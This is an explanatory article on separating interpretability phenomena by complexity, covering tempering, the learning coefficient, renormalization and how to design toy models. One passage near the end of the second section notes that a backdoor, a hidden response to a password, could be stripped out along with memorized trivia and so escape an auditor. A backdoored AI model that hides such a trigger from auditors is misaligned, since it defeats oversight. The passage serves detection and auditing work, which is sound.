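# Separating interpretability phenomena by complexity, and the design of toy models

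## What is a toy model, and what does it mean to separate phenomena by complexity?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for mechanisms, the computations inside a network that produce a given behaviour. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, so nobody has a design that explains what they do. Researchers therefore do much of their work on toy models, which are simplified networks paired with simplified data and built to reproduce one phenomenon under controlled conditions.

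Even a toy model can contain several mechanisms at once, some of them short general rules and others long lists of special cases. Dmitry Vaintrob's January 2025 blog post *Paper club: He et al. on modular arithmetic (part I)* proposes that researchers separate such mechanisms by complexity and study them individually. A small imaginary network is enough to introduce the vocabulary needed to understand this proposal.

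### A network that adds hours

Imagine a network that adds hours on a twelve-hour clock numbered 0 to 11. Given 9 and 5, it should answer 2. There are 144 such sums. Imagine also that someone has tampered with six entries in the answer key. For example, the key now gives 4 for 3 + 8 instead of 11.

The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program feeds in example sums and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights are fixed. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, so 9 + 5 and 2 + 2 produce different activations with the same weights.

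Most current language models are transformers, and the clock network can be a tiny one. It reads three symbols ("9", "5" and "=") and holds a list of activations for each. These lists pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so it can move information about the 9 and the 5 to the position of the "=". The other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one set of weights, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by another set of weights. Each part adds its result to the list already at that position.

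After the last block, a final set of weights turns the activations at the "=" into twelve scores, called logits, one for each hour. To get the probability of an hour, the network takes the exponential of that hour's logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all twelve. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call the notion "central yet elusive" and settle on defining features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In the clock network, a plausible feature is the angle of the first hour on the dial. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron (one entry in the list of activations). One neuron may respond to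 both cats and cars, as Bereska and Gavves report.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable piece of computation. In the example, it might consist of the attention weights that fetch the two angles and the perceptron weights that combine them into the angle of the sum. Researchers have found such circuits in real networks. In *Paper replication walkthrough*, Neel Nanda and Jess Smith retrained a network on clock-like addition and showed that one can read intermediate steps of its trigonometric method from the activations, and some of the method directly from the weights.

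### Memorizing, generalizing and counting bits

Suppose the training program shows the network 100 of the 144 sums and keeps the other 44 as a test. The network could fit the 100 by storing them. In a lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola calls this the filing cabinet, a program that stores each example with its answer and looks up the answer when the same example comes up again. Such a network would make no errors on the 100 sums it stored, but it could only guess at the other 44 and would get about one in twelve right. A network that has learned the rule of the clock would get the unseen sums right too, except where somebody tampered with the answer key.

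Settings that look minor can affect which of these a network ends up with. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, trained over a thousand small networks on a task with strings of 1s and 0s. Among other settings, it varied weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training. With too little weight decay, the networks never got past memorizing. With more, they memorized first and generalized later, and with still more, they generalized without memorizing first. With too much, they learned nothing.

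A gap between training and test accuracy is the standard sign of memorization, but it is a crude one. *The generalization phase diagram* (Vaintrob, 2025) gives the example of French verbs. Regular verbs follow a rule, while irregular ones have to be memorized. Any reasonably large collection of French text contains both kinds in both its training and test halves, so a program that has memorized the irregular verbs will do well on the test. Comparing the two scores therefore doesn't show which verbs the program handles by rule and which it has memorized.

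Complexity offers a finer measure. The complexity of a mechanism is the amount of description it needs, in bits or some equivalent unit. For the clock, picking one hour out of twelve takes about 3.6 bits, so a table of all 144 answers takes about 516. The rule is "add, and take away 12 if the total reaches 12". On a clock with 113 hours the table would swell to some 87,000 bits while the rule stayed about as short as before. Each tampered answer, meanwhile, needs an entry of its own: roughly 7 bits to pick out the sum and 3.5 to give the false answer. (For tasks with yes-or-no answers, *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* uses a cruder price of one bit per memorized example.)

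A single exception takes only about 11 bits, less than almost any rule, but exceptions belong to a high level of complexity because each one covers a single case. In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob rates a circuit by its importance (the number of cases it applies to) divided by its complexity. Even if the clock rule took 100 bits to write down, that would be less than one bit for each of the 138 sums it gets right, whereas an exception takes 11 bits for one sum. A program with little memory should therefore store the rule first and add exceptions only as room allows, so the rule belongs to a low level of complexity.

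Vaintrob notes that measuring these bit counts exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated complexity using lossy compression, which measures roughly how far a network can be compressed while tolerating some error. They found that in networks trained with suitable regularization, such as weight decay, complexity rises while the network memorizes and then falls.

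### Four kinds of model

Physicists used toy models long before machine learning researchers did. The Ising model of a magnet, in its simplest form, includes only interactions between neighbouring atoms, yet it reproduces the sudden change from magnetic to non-magnetic behaviour at a critical temperature. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu (2026) argues that the term needs a new definition in AI. Nature fixes the data in physics, so physicists can simplify only the theory, whereas AI researchers can also design the data. Liu therefore defines a model as a network plus data, and sorts models into four zones according to whether each part is simple or complex.

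| Zone | Data | Network | One of Liu's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Simple | A study of how sparse attention (attention to only a few positions) emerges in training |
| 2 | Simple | Complex | Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs*, which pairs controlled tasks with real language models |
| 3 | Complex | Simple | Fitting a network with a built-in symmetry to observed data, to test whether the data have that symmetry |
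| 4 | Complex | Complex | An image-generating diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs |

Liu counts everything outside Zone 4 as a toy model, and the clock network falls in Zone 1. This broad definition includes the Zone 3 example, which uses a network to study the data, whereas interpretability researchers usually want a toy model to reproduce a phenomenon inside a network. Liu also treats simplicity as a matter of degree and recommends moving from a toy model towards a realistic one by changing one property at a time.

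"Complex" in this scheme describes what goes into training and has no direct bearing on how complex the resulting mechanisms are. The clock network is very simple on both of Liu's axes, yet it contains both a rule that takes few resources to implement and six exceptions that take many. Shrinking the model does not by itself separate the rule from the exceptions.

A toy model also differs from a model organism, another kind of constructed test case. In the usual sense, a model organism is a large model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on a small, chosen set of examples) to show a particular behaviour, such as giving false answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The behaviour is artificial, but the network keeps nearly all the mechanisms of an ordinary large model, so it is more realistic than a toy model and much harder to understand completely. Vaintrob's posts use "model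 organism" more loosely, for any trained network that an experimenter is studying.

### What the proposal asks for

Vaintrob wrote his January posts while working at PIBBSS, an AI-safety research organisation. In *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo* (2025), which announced the series, he committed to at least three posts a week, warned that the writing would be of draft quality, and said he expected to be wrong about some things. The phrase "separation of phenomena at different complexities" appears almost in passing in the *Paper club* post, where he praises a paper by He and colleagues on small transformers that do modular arithmetic. He liked that it compared examples the network learns at a higher complexity with examples it learns at a lower one, where it generalizes only in part. A footnote in the same post lists what a good toy model needs. These remarks are best read as a working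 researcher's advice, since he reports no experiment of his own.

Vaintrob's *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), another post from the same month, comes closest to a full statement. It holds that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Researchers usually train a network, find a circuit and report it. Vaintrob wants them to decide beforehand how general a behaviour must be for the explanation to cover it. Because generality is hard to measure directly, he accepts test loss as a proxy. The researcher chooses the level of loss at which the explanation should hold and leaves out whatever the network does to reduce the loss further.

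He also proposes a way to isolate the chosen level. A researcher would define a scale from 0, where the network answers at random, to 1, the trained network, measure the loss at points in between, and run the experiment on the degraded network whose loss matches the level of interest. Copies saved earlier in training could serve as these points, but Vaintrob thinks they are poorly suited to this because networks often learn their less general behaviours first. He prefers to sample random weights that lie near the trained ones and give the chosen loss, using an algorithm that combines ordinary training steps with added noise. The noise should remove the circuits that take many bits but lower the loss only a little. In the clock network, it would remove the six exceptions and leave the rule, so a researcher could study the rule without having to work out which weights were there for the exceptions.

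It is unclear how cleanly this would work in a network of any size. In the comments under the post, Vaintrob compares the method to heating hydrogen gas until all its molecules break up into atoms. He says that different forces in physics matter at scales many orders of magnitude apart, but concedes that this probably does not hold in AI. For most phenomena, he expects degradation to switch off the unwanted behaviour only partially.

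A commenter raised what seems to be a harder case, an algorithm that has a short description but works only in a large network. If we separate phenomena by varying network size, shrinking the network would remove this simple algorithm early, perhaps before some of the memorized clutter. The choice of what to vary therefore matters, and Vaintrob allows that in many contexts there are probably better choices than loss.

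### Marr's levels

The word "levels" can cause confusion with David Marr's three levels of analysis, an older scheme from neuroscience. Zhonghao He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge interpretability researchers to adopt Marr's scheme in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. (This is not the He whose modular arithmetic Vaintrob discusses.) They illustrate it with a cash register, describing the same act of adding at each level. At the level of computation, the register performs addition. At the level of algorithm, it might add decimal digits, starting with the least significant and carrying when a column exceeds nine. At the level of implementation, it is an arrangement of gears or silicon circuits.

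Different levels of complexity involve different mechanisms, and each mechanism can be described at all of Marr's levels. The clock network's rule computes addition modulo 12 by combining angles, and certain weights carry this out. The network's false answer to 3 + 8 comes from other weights, which detect that pair and override the rule to produce a 4. Zhonghao He and colleagues ask researchers to state which of Marr's levels their claims concern. Vaintrob's demand adds to this, because a claim about the algorithm could still be about the rule alone or about the exceptions as well.

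The two schemes also differ in how much a finding at one level helps at another. Marr's descriptions have to agree with one another, so knowing the hardware or the task narrows down the possible algorithms. A finding at one level of complexity is much less useful at another. Someone who understood the rule of the clock perfectly could not tell from it which six sums had false answers. This partial independence is one reason separate study looks feasible. But an exception has to override the rule somewhere in the weights, and there a researcher cannot describe one without the other.

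## Why study simple and complex mechanisms apart?

In *Paper club*, Vaintrob praises separating phenomena by complexity and refers to an earlier post for his reasons. That post is most probably *Dmitry's Koan* or *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, a short clarification he wrote a day later. Together the two posts contain a fairly definite argument, though neither lays it out in numbered premises.

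### From many mechanisms to many explanations

A trained network's weights can usually be changed in many directions without much effect on its answers, especially its answers to unseen examples. Vaintrob suggests that a typical network for reading handwritten digits uses at most a tenth of its parameters. Training can use the rest to memorize examples, and he cites results that each of these spare directions has room for roughly one. He adds that many networks are not trained long enough for this to happen. But a thoroughly trained network probably contains some widely used mechanisms, a great many that serve a single case, and many in between.

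None of these mechanisms is exact. Photographs can be blurry and labels can be wrong. The training set is a finite sample of the world, and training begins from random weights, so a second run ends with different weights. Even a network that has learned the right method may only approximate it. For example, a network whose non-linear function turns negative numbers into zero computes straight segments joined at corners, so it can come close to a cosine but never match it. An explanation therefore has to leave something out. Someone who describes the clock network as adding angles is right to ignore small errors in the angles.

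The best explanation of a model depends on how much detail we leave out. Vaintrob gives the example of a table of which word tends to follow the previous two or three. The table needs no neural network and runs on a home computer, yet he reckons that it accounts for almost all the improvement in loss that a large Llama language model makes over a random network. By that measure, the table explains Llama very well, but it doesn't explain how Llama summarizes an article. An explanation that covered all of the loss would be no better, because it would have to describe each memorized example and each accident of training.

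A single explanation of a whole network mixes different levels of complexity. For example, a researcher might find a circuit that accounts for 90% of the loss improvement on some task. The other 10% could be noise, memorized cases, or a second general mechanism that the researcher missed, and the percentage would be the same in all three situations.

In the follow-up, Vaintrob also describes a practical danger. Researchers usually find a circuit by interfering with the network, which harms its performance. They may find a real circuit, or a patchwork of pieces from unrelated circuits that looks coherent only because of how they set up the experiment. Vaintrob proposes repeating the experiment on a degraded network. If the effect remains and the interference no longer reduces performance much, a patchwork becomes less likely, because the degraded network has fewer stray pieces that could form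 one.

Vaintrob applies this to *Look Before You Leap*, which copied activations from one phrase into another. Copying into late layers made the network answer with the wrong phrase's context, while copying into early layers did not, because later layers corrected the mistake. In summary, early layers gather the context and late layers only process it further. The word "only" makes this a claim about completeness, which depends on precision. Vaintrob proposes measuring the loss after copying into late layers and comparing it with the loss of networks degraded by different amounts. If the losses matched at some level of degradation, "only" would be justified at that level. He gives no results for this experiment.

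This is a reason for researchers to state the precision at which an explanation holds, but not yet a reason to study the levels separately. Studying them separately also requires that the mechanisms cluster at distinct levels of complexity, with gaps between the levels, so that a researcher can drop the complex mechanisms and leave the simple ones intact.

### Putting a price on a bit

An invented example shows what such room would look like. A program has to give the gender of 1,000 French nouns, half of them feminine. With no instructions, it guesses and gets 500 wrong. The rule "nouns ending in -e are feminine" takes 10 bits and leaves 100 errors. An exception for nouns in -age, such as *le fromage*, takes another 10 bits and leaves 30 errors. The program has to list the last 30 nouns, including *la main* and *le musée*, one at a time. Each takes 12 bits, of which 10 pick the noun out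 of 1,000 and 2 are for bookkeeping.

| Program | Bits | Errors | Best when one bit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 500 | more than 40 errors |
| Rule | 10 | 100 | 7 to 40 errors |
| Rule and one exception | 20 | 30 | 0.083 to 7 errors |
| Rule, exception and 30 memorized nouns | 380 | 0 | less than 0.083 errors |

The two middle columns describe the precision-complexity trade-off, the relation between how complex a program may be and how accurate the best such program is. To choose a point on it, one sets a price for each bit, measured in errors, and looks for the program with the lowest total:

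total cost = errors + price × bits

Each program's total is its number of errors plus a weight times its length in bits, and the lowest total is best. At a weight of 1, the four programs total 500, 110, 50 and 380, so the rule with its exception is best. The best program changes at three weights. The rule removes 400 errors and adds 10 bits, so it lowers the total at any weight under 40. The exception removes 70 errors and adds 10 bits, so it lowers the total at any weight under 7. Memorizing a noun removes one error and adds 12 bits, so it lowers the total only at weights under 1/12, or about 0.083.

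The values 7 and 0.083 differ by a factor of 84, so a researcher who aimed for the middle of that range could be off by a factor of nine in either direction and still study the same program. Separating mechanisms by complexity depends on gaps this wide. The values 40 and 7 differ by less than a factor of six, so a rough method might well fail to isolate the rule from its exception.

Memorizing one more case is always an option, so the best program leaves out any mechanism that fixes fewer cases per bit than memorization does. For example, it would leave out a pattern that took 30 bits and fixed two nouns, because memorizing both nouns would take only 24 bits.

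### Tempering

Nobody can list the programs inside a real network and how many bits each one takes, but tempering, a method from statistical physics, lets researchers study the trade-off indirectly. It is the noisy sampling that Vaintrob recommends for degrading a network. The researcher draws random weights from the neighbourhood of the trained ones, with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss of the drawn weights and T is a number called the temperature. Near zero temperature, the draw almost always gives weights with close to the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. Raising the temperature makes weights with higher loss more likely.

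A simplified calculation shows why complex mechanisms tend to go first. Suppose each bit in a mechanism's description halves the share of nearby weights in which the mechanism still works. A mechanism of *b* bits then survives in a share of 2⁻ᵇ. If it lowers the loss by Δ, tempering makes each of those weights exp(Δ/T) times more likely. The odds that a sampled network contains the mechanism are therefore about

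2⁻ᵇ × exp(Δ/T)

These odds are better than even when Δ/b, the loss saved per bit, exceeds T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. A higher temperature therefore raises the saving required per bit. If we count each wrong gender as one unit of loss and set T to 1, a memorized noun has odds of about 1 in 1,500, while the -age exception is practically certain to survive. The calculation treats mechanisms as independent, which real ones are not.

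In practice, the balance between the training steps and the added noise sets the temperature. According to Vaintrob, sampling tends to take more compute than fine-tuning a network but less than retraining it, depending on how unbiased the samples need to be.

It is less clear which temperature to use. Most experiments take a value from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe that depends only on the number of training examples. It corresponds roughly to the gain from memorizing one example, so it is close to the floor of 0.083 in the French program. Vaintrob thinks this temperature is wrong for most interpretability work, which explains behaviour far more roughly. In *Dmitry's Koan*, he suggests degrading a language model by the difference between its loss and that of a much stronger model. In the comments, though, he calls scales of this kind "much too fine for most modern experiments" and recommends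 degrading the network as far as possible while the result still holds. That amounts to trying a range of temperatures and seeing where the effect disappears.

### The learning coefficient

Tempering also yields a numerical measure of complexity, which comes from singular learning theory, a field Watanabe founded. According to Jesse Hoogland in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), the theory's core idea is that the geometry of the loss landscape contains a lot of information about a network's internal structure. This landscape is the loss plotted as a height above every possible setting of the weights. In a broad, flat valley, many settings work about equally well, so specifying one that is good enough takes few bits.

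The learning coefficient, written λ, makes this precise. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the acceptable range is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. The loss *w*⁴ is much flatter at the bottom, and its λ is 1/4. Ten independent weights with squared losses give λ = 5. An ordinary bowl-shaped valley therefore has a λ of half the number of weights, and flatter valleys have a smaller λ. Finding a good enough setting takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits, so making ε a thousand times smaller adds roughly 10λ bits.

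Watanabe showed how λ enters into learning from *n* examples. A quantity called the free energy, *F*, measures how much probability Bayesian learning gives to a region of weights, with lower values meaning more probability. For large *n*, leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. This is again a sum of error and complexity. Consider a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one with L = 0.05 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 135 and 395, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 they are about 1,046 and 961, and the complex one wins. The switch comes at around 8,100 examples.

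To estimate λ for a trained network, a researcher tempers it, measures how far the total loss on the training set rises on average, and divides the rise by the temperature:

λ ≈ (average loss of tempered networks − loss of trained network) / T

Watanabe chose the temperature T = ln n. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced this estimate for neural networks. They call the result the local learning coefficient because the sampling stays close to one trained solution.

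The theory behind the formula is more fragile than the measurement. For example, suppose the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*². For tolerances well above a hundred-millionth, the first term dominates and λ looks like 1/4. For much smaller tolerances, which is the limit the theorem describes, the small second term dominates and λ becomes 1/2. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that this is normal, because any small mismatch between an idealized mechanism and the real network destroys the exact flatness that the theory relies on. He also argues that the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's prediction can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. He still values the measurements. In his work with Nina Panickssery on modular addition, for instance, the estimate of λ tracked the description length of what memorizing and generalizing networks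 had learned. But he would interpret the estimate as physicists interpret a heat capacity, as a property of the system at a given temperature.

This makes the coefficient better suited to Vaintrob's purpose than its official theory implies. If a network contains mechanisms at several levels, we would expect its measured complexity to vary with precision. In the French program, too, the amount of complexity worth adding depends on the penalty for complexity. If there are gaps between levels, measured complexity should stay roughly flat across each gap and change near the penalties at which a mechanism drops out.

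### Renormalization

With tempering, a researcher finds out by experiment what happens without the finer mechanisms. Physicists can sometimes use a family of methods called renormalization to work out beforehand that they can safely leave out fine detail.

The simplest textbook case is a single row of atoms, each a small magnet that points up or down. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. We can remove every second atom by summing over both of its possible directions, then find the new coupling K′ that makes the remaining atoms behave exactly as before. This gives tanh K′ = (tanh K)². If K starts at 1, it falls to about 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 over three rounds, and at large enough scales the atoms look independent. Physicists call a quantity that shrinks like this irrelevant and one that grows relevant, and a theory of large-scale behaviour needs to keep only the relevant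 ones.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want something similar for neural networks. Their goal is for interpretability tools to come with guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when one can ignore small fluctuations at a chosen level of description, a property they call separation of scales. This goal is more ambitious than Vaintrob's original advice because it would bound the influence of whatever the researcher left out. Vaintrob is a coauthor, so the paper develops his line of thought and isn't independent support for it.

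Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest detail that a network has learned to resolve, given its data, design and training. An explicit cutoff comes from the researcher's tool. For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a dictionary of features. With a small dictionary it may find one feature for scientists, and with a larger one, separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, so the size of the dictionary is an explicit cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one, because otherwise the tool would draw distinctions that the network never learned.

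Much of this is still a proposal. The authors don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. They conjecture that trained networks arrange features in a hierarchy along some natural scale, and they point to suggestive evidence, such as directions in which activations barely vary. Physics starts with an obvious scale, such as distance, but nobody has established one for networks. Candidates include the noise level in image generators, the length of a stretch of text and the depth of a layer. Renormalization also needs a notion of which parts are close to each other, and in a network this depends on the context. If researchers choose badly, coarse-graining could produce a description more cryptic than the original. The authors say that researchers have to answer several questions for each new method, including under what conditions scales separate.

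Even a proof would leave a gap in the argument, because scale is not the same as complexity. A spelling rule concerns a few neighbouring letters and may take very few bits to describe, while the tone of an essay extends over pages and may take a great many bits to recognize. A method that averaged away the fine-grained detail of a text would lose the simple mechanism and keep the complex one.

### Rival measures of complexity

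Complexity has a similar problem, because different measures of it can rank mechanisms differently. One commenter under *Dmitry's Koan* compared limits on a network's size with limits on its data. A small network with unlimited data should model the most common parts of the data and neglect the rare parts. A large network with little data should model everything roughly but miss the fine details. "Memorization" would mean learning rare cases in the first setting and learning fine details in the second.

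Vaintrob agreed that other measures deserve study, and he thought the differences between them could be useful. Short training tends to leave simple circuits that lean towards memorization, whereas tempering removes memorized material. Combining the two might remove behaviours at both ends of a range and leave those in the middle. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this. If a mechanism survived several kinds of degradation, the choice of measure would matter less. There is some precedent in physics, where, as Greenspan and colleagues note, many ways of coarse-graining lead to the same large-scale theory.

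The ideal measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, is also out of reach because no algorithm can compute it in general. Limiting how long the programs may run makes the problem solvable in principle, but the search is still infeasible for anything large. Sampling near the trained weights avoids the search by estimating the local learning coefficient instead. If a network does a simple job in a roundabout way, this coefficient will tend to reflect the roundabout way.

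This may be an advantage for interpretability, which aims to explain the network that exists, not the best one that could exist. The two can differ greatly. In the parity problem, for example, the task is to report whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions of a string is odd. The rule is very short, so it would be an excellent point on the ideal trade-off curve, but ordinary training can't find it in any reasonable time when there are many hidden positions. A researcher who relied on the ideal curve would expect a mechanism that no trained network has.

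### When there are no gaps

The most serious difficulty is that there may be no clear gaps between mechanisms in which to place a threshold. Suppose the French program had, in place of its single exception, a series of exceptions at 10 bits each that fixed 35, 18, 9, 5 and 3 nouns. They would fix 3.5, 1.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 nouns per bit. Wherever the researcher set the minimum number of nouns per bit, some exception would be close to it, neither clearly included nor clearly excluded. Language data may well be like this, since skills and facts range from very common to very rare with no obvious break.

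Vaintrob gives a mathematical case in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Engineers sometimes approximate a large table of weights by the product of two thinner tables. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the large table's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. In real networks, he reports, the bulk of these values roughly follows a power law, where the *i*-th value is *i* to the power −α and α is around 0.3 to 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th values are 1, 0.40, 0.16 and 0.06, and the 101st is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th. To apply singular learning theory here, one has to pick a cutoff and treat all values below it as zero and all values above it as large. Vaintrob concludes that the resulting prediction fails badly and gets even the form of the power law wrong. This calculation covers only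 one simplified kind of learning, but it damages the strong version of his own proposal, which also needs a clean cutoff.

A continuum would matter less if the gaps only had to be local. In his replies to comments, Vaintrob suggests that a simple circuit may be far enough in temperature from its interactions with other circuits to study on its own, even if most phenomena decay more messily. To understand one circuit, a researcher only needs the result to stay stable over some range of temperatures around the chosen one, which a sweep can check. If the result changes steadily across the whole sweep, the researcher can still report how it changes, but can't list separate mechanisms.

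Messy decay also makes any single degraded network a poor guide to the simple core. A commenter imagined a network with a robust circuit and two fragile ones, A and B. In most degraded networks sampled at a given loss, either A or B might be broken, but not both. A researcher who looked at only one sample would count the surviving fragile circuit as part of the simple core. Drawing many samples would expose the mistake, because only the robust circuit would appear in nearly all of them.

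Neither remedy helps with a mechanism that is rare but important. Errors are counted over all inputs, so a mechanism that acts on one input in a million reduces error very little per bit, and tempering removes it along with the memorized trivia. A hidden response to a password would be such a mechanism, and a safety auditor would want to find it. Weighting errors by the harm they do would solve the problem only for harms that somebody had thought to include. An auditor would therefore have to examine the removed mechanisms as closely as the remaining ones.

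## What makes a toy model a good one?

Researchers can judge a method for separating mechanisms only on networks whose mechanisms they can check, so their choice of toy model matters a lot. Vaintrob calls this choice perhaps the most important thing to get right in papers of this kind. His short footnote on the subject contains five separate requirements but no procedure for checking them. A researcher can turn each requirement into a test.

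### Five tests

A good toy model shows the behaviour in question and lets researchers rule out simpler explanations of it. Suppose the clock network, trained on 100 of its 144 sums, gets two-thirds of the unseen sums right. It may have partly learned the rule, or it may have memorized the 100 sums and learned only that order doesn't matter. In the second case, it could answer 5 + 9 from 9 + 5 and would score about 67%. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers can list them beforehand, work out what score each predicts, and choose test questions on which the scores differ. Here, that means keeping both orders of a test sum out of training. A toy model can also be too simple to show the behaviour. Vaintrob's example is linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. Networks that learn it don't show grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long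 after the network has fitted the training examples.

Researchers must also be able to find the mechanism and tell it apart from noise and from other mechanisms that would do the same job. One simple check is to retrain the network from different random weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer, judged by a fixed threshold, had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Someone who trained a single network and described "the" parity circuit would have had a better than one in three chance of describing a minority solution. Borderline cases also take a lot of work to settle. The work required for an audit grew roughly with the inverse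 square of the gap it had to resolve, so a gap ten times smaller took about a hundred times as much work.

The numbers in a toy model must not be so small that the problem becomes trivial. On a clock with two hours, the whole table of sums has four entries and takes four bits. The table is probably a shorter program than any statement of the rule, so nobody could separate the rule from memorized cases. To guard against this, a researcher can work out how well guessing, lookup and elimination would do at the chosen size.

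The large numbers in a toy model have to be large enough to show asymptotic behaviour, the regularity that a system approaches as some size grows. Otherwise the researcher may report a finite-size effect, a result that appears only because some quantity in the model is small. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment at two or three sizes and seeing whether the result settles down or follows a steady trend. A model can also be too large, which makes repeating the experiment impractical.

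Finally, the behaviour must be a kind that plausibly occurs in leading systems. Vaintrob asks only for a "potentially representative" example, so a researcher can apply this test before running anything on a large model, by naming the behaviour's counterpart in the large model and a measurement that would work on both models. A toy model typically fails this test when something works in it and in the real model for entirely different reasons, which Liu lists as a common criticism of toy models.

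### Designing a small arithmetic model

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a small transformer stops relying on memorized rules and starts working out unfamiliar ones from examples. This is a question about in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Each input shows a few pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule

y = a × x + b (modulo p)

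and ends with a new x. "Modulo p" means that numbers wrap round at p, as hours do at 12. The pair (a, b) is the latent task, the hidden parameters that generated the input. With p = 31, a = 3 and b = 5, the input might show 4 → 17 and 10 → 4 and then ask for 7, and the right answer is 26. To keep things clean, a is never 0 and no x appears twice in an input. The researcher has to choose the modulus, the depth of the network and the number of latent tasks to train on.

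The modulus should be prime, so that any two examples with different x values determine the rule. With a modulus of 30, two examples whose x values differ by 15 show only whether a is odd or even, so many rules fit both.

| Modulus | Possible latent tasks | Answers not ruled out after four examples | Different questions with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 31 | 930 | 27 | 25 million |
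| 113 | 12,656 | 109 | 18 billion |

Under any of these rules, different values of x give different values of y. At a modulus of 5, a network that has seen four examples can always answer correctly by picking the one value of y that is left, without knowing a or b. At 31, guessing among the unused values succeeds less than 4% of the time. At 113 it succeeds even less often, but there are about 700 times as many questions as at 31. A researcher could run all 25 million questions at 31 through a small network and measure its errors exactly, whereas at 113 sampling would be more practical. A modulus of 31 looks like a sensible compromise, with extra runs at 17 and 61 to see whether the results change in a regular way.

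Depth is harder to choose. A network with one transformer block can collect the examples at the final position, but it then has to do everything else in a single perceptron, which might amount to a lookup table. A network with two blocks could infer the rule in one and apply it in the other. But each added block makes the network harder to interpret, because it multiplies the routes a signal can take. If each block has four attention heads, which move information in parallel, a signal can pass through one head or bypass them all, then pass through the perceptron or bypass it. That gives ten routes through one block, 100 through two and 10,000 through four. The sensible choice is the shallowest network that reliably shows the behaviour, even if that turns out to need four blocks and makes the mechanism much harder to find.

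The number of training tasks determines whether storing a list of them or using a general method takes fewer bits. Picking one latent task out of 930 takes about 9.9 bits, so a list of 8 tasks takes 79 bits and a list of 512 takes about 5,000. If the general method took 500 bits, an ideal program would switch to it at around 50 tasks. Real networks may not switch there, so the researcher should train on 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks and measure performance on the remaining tasks. Those remaining tasks are needed to test out-of-distribution generalization, which is success on tasks of a kind absent from training.

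The network trained on 8 tasks can also be checked for memorization. A single example is usually enough to identify one of 8 known tasks, so a network that has memorized the list should answer correctly about nine times in ten after seeing one. The general method would be right at most one time in 30, because 30 different rules still fit the example. With 512 training tasks, this check is nearly useless, because around 17 of the memorized tasks would fit one example and the two mechanisms would score almost equally badly.

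The design is weakest on representativeness. Large language models work out hidden properties of a text, such as its language or genre, but no two examples determine these properties exactly, and the rules of fiction and non-fiction overlap in a way that two pairs (a, b) do not. The researcher could add noise to the answers or let the rules share parts, one change at a time, but each change would make the toy model somewhat harder to analyze.

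The same tension arises when researchers design more transparent networks. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), describes a trade-off between staying close to leading language models, so that findings transfer, and building something much easier to interpret. The funder was willing to consider a range of points along it. One of its suggested projects, which is close to Vaintrob's proposal, is to train a network with an added penalty that pushes computation into the earliest possible layers, so that shallow heuristics end up there and the late layers contain only sophisticated circuits. However, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this whole area, which it thought had attracted more interest than its tractability deserved.

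### Few parameters, hard interpretation

Even very small networks can be hard to understand. In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it.

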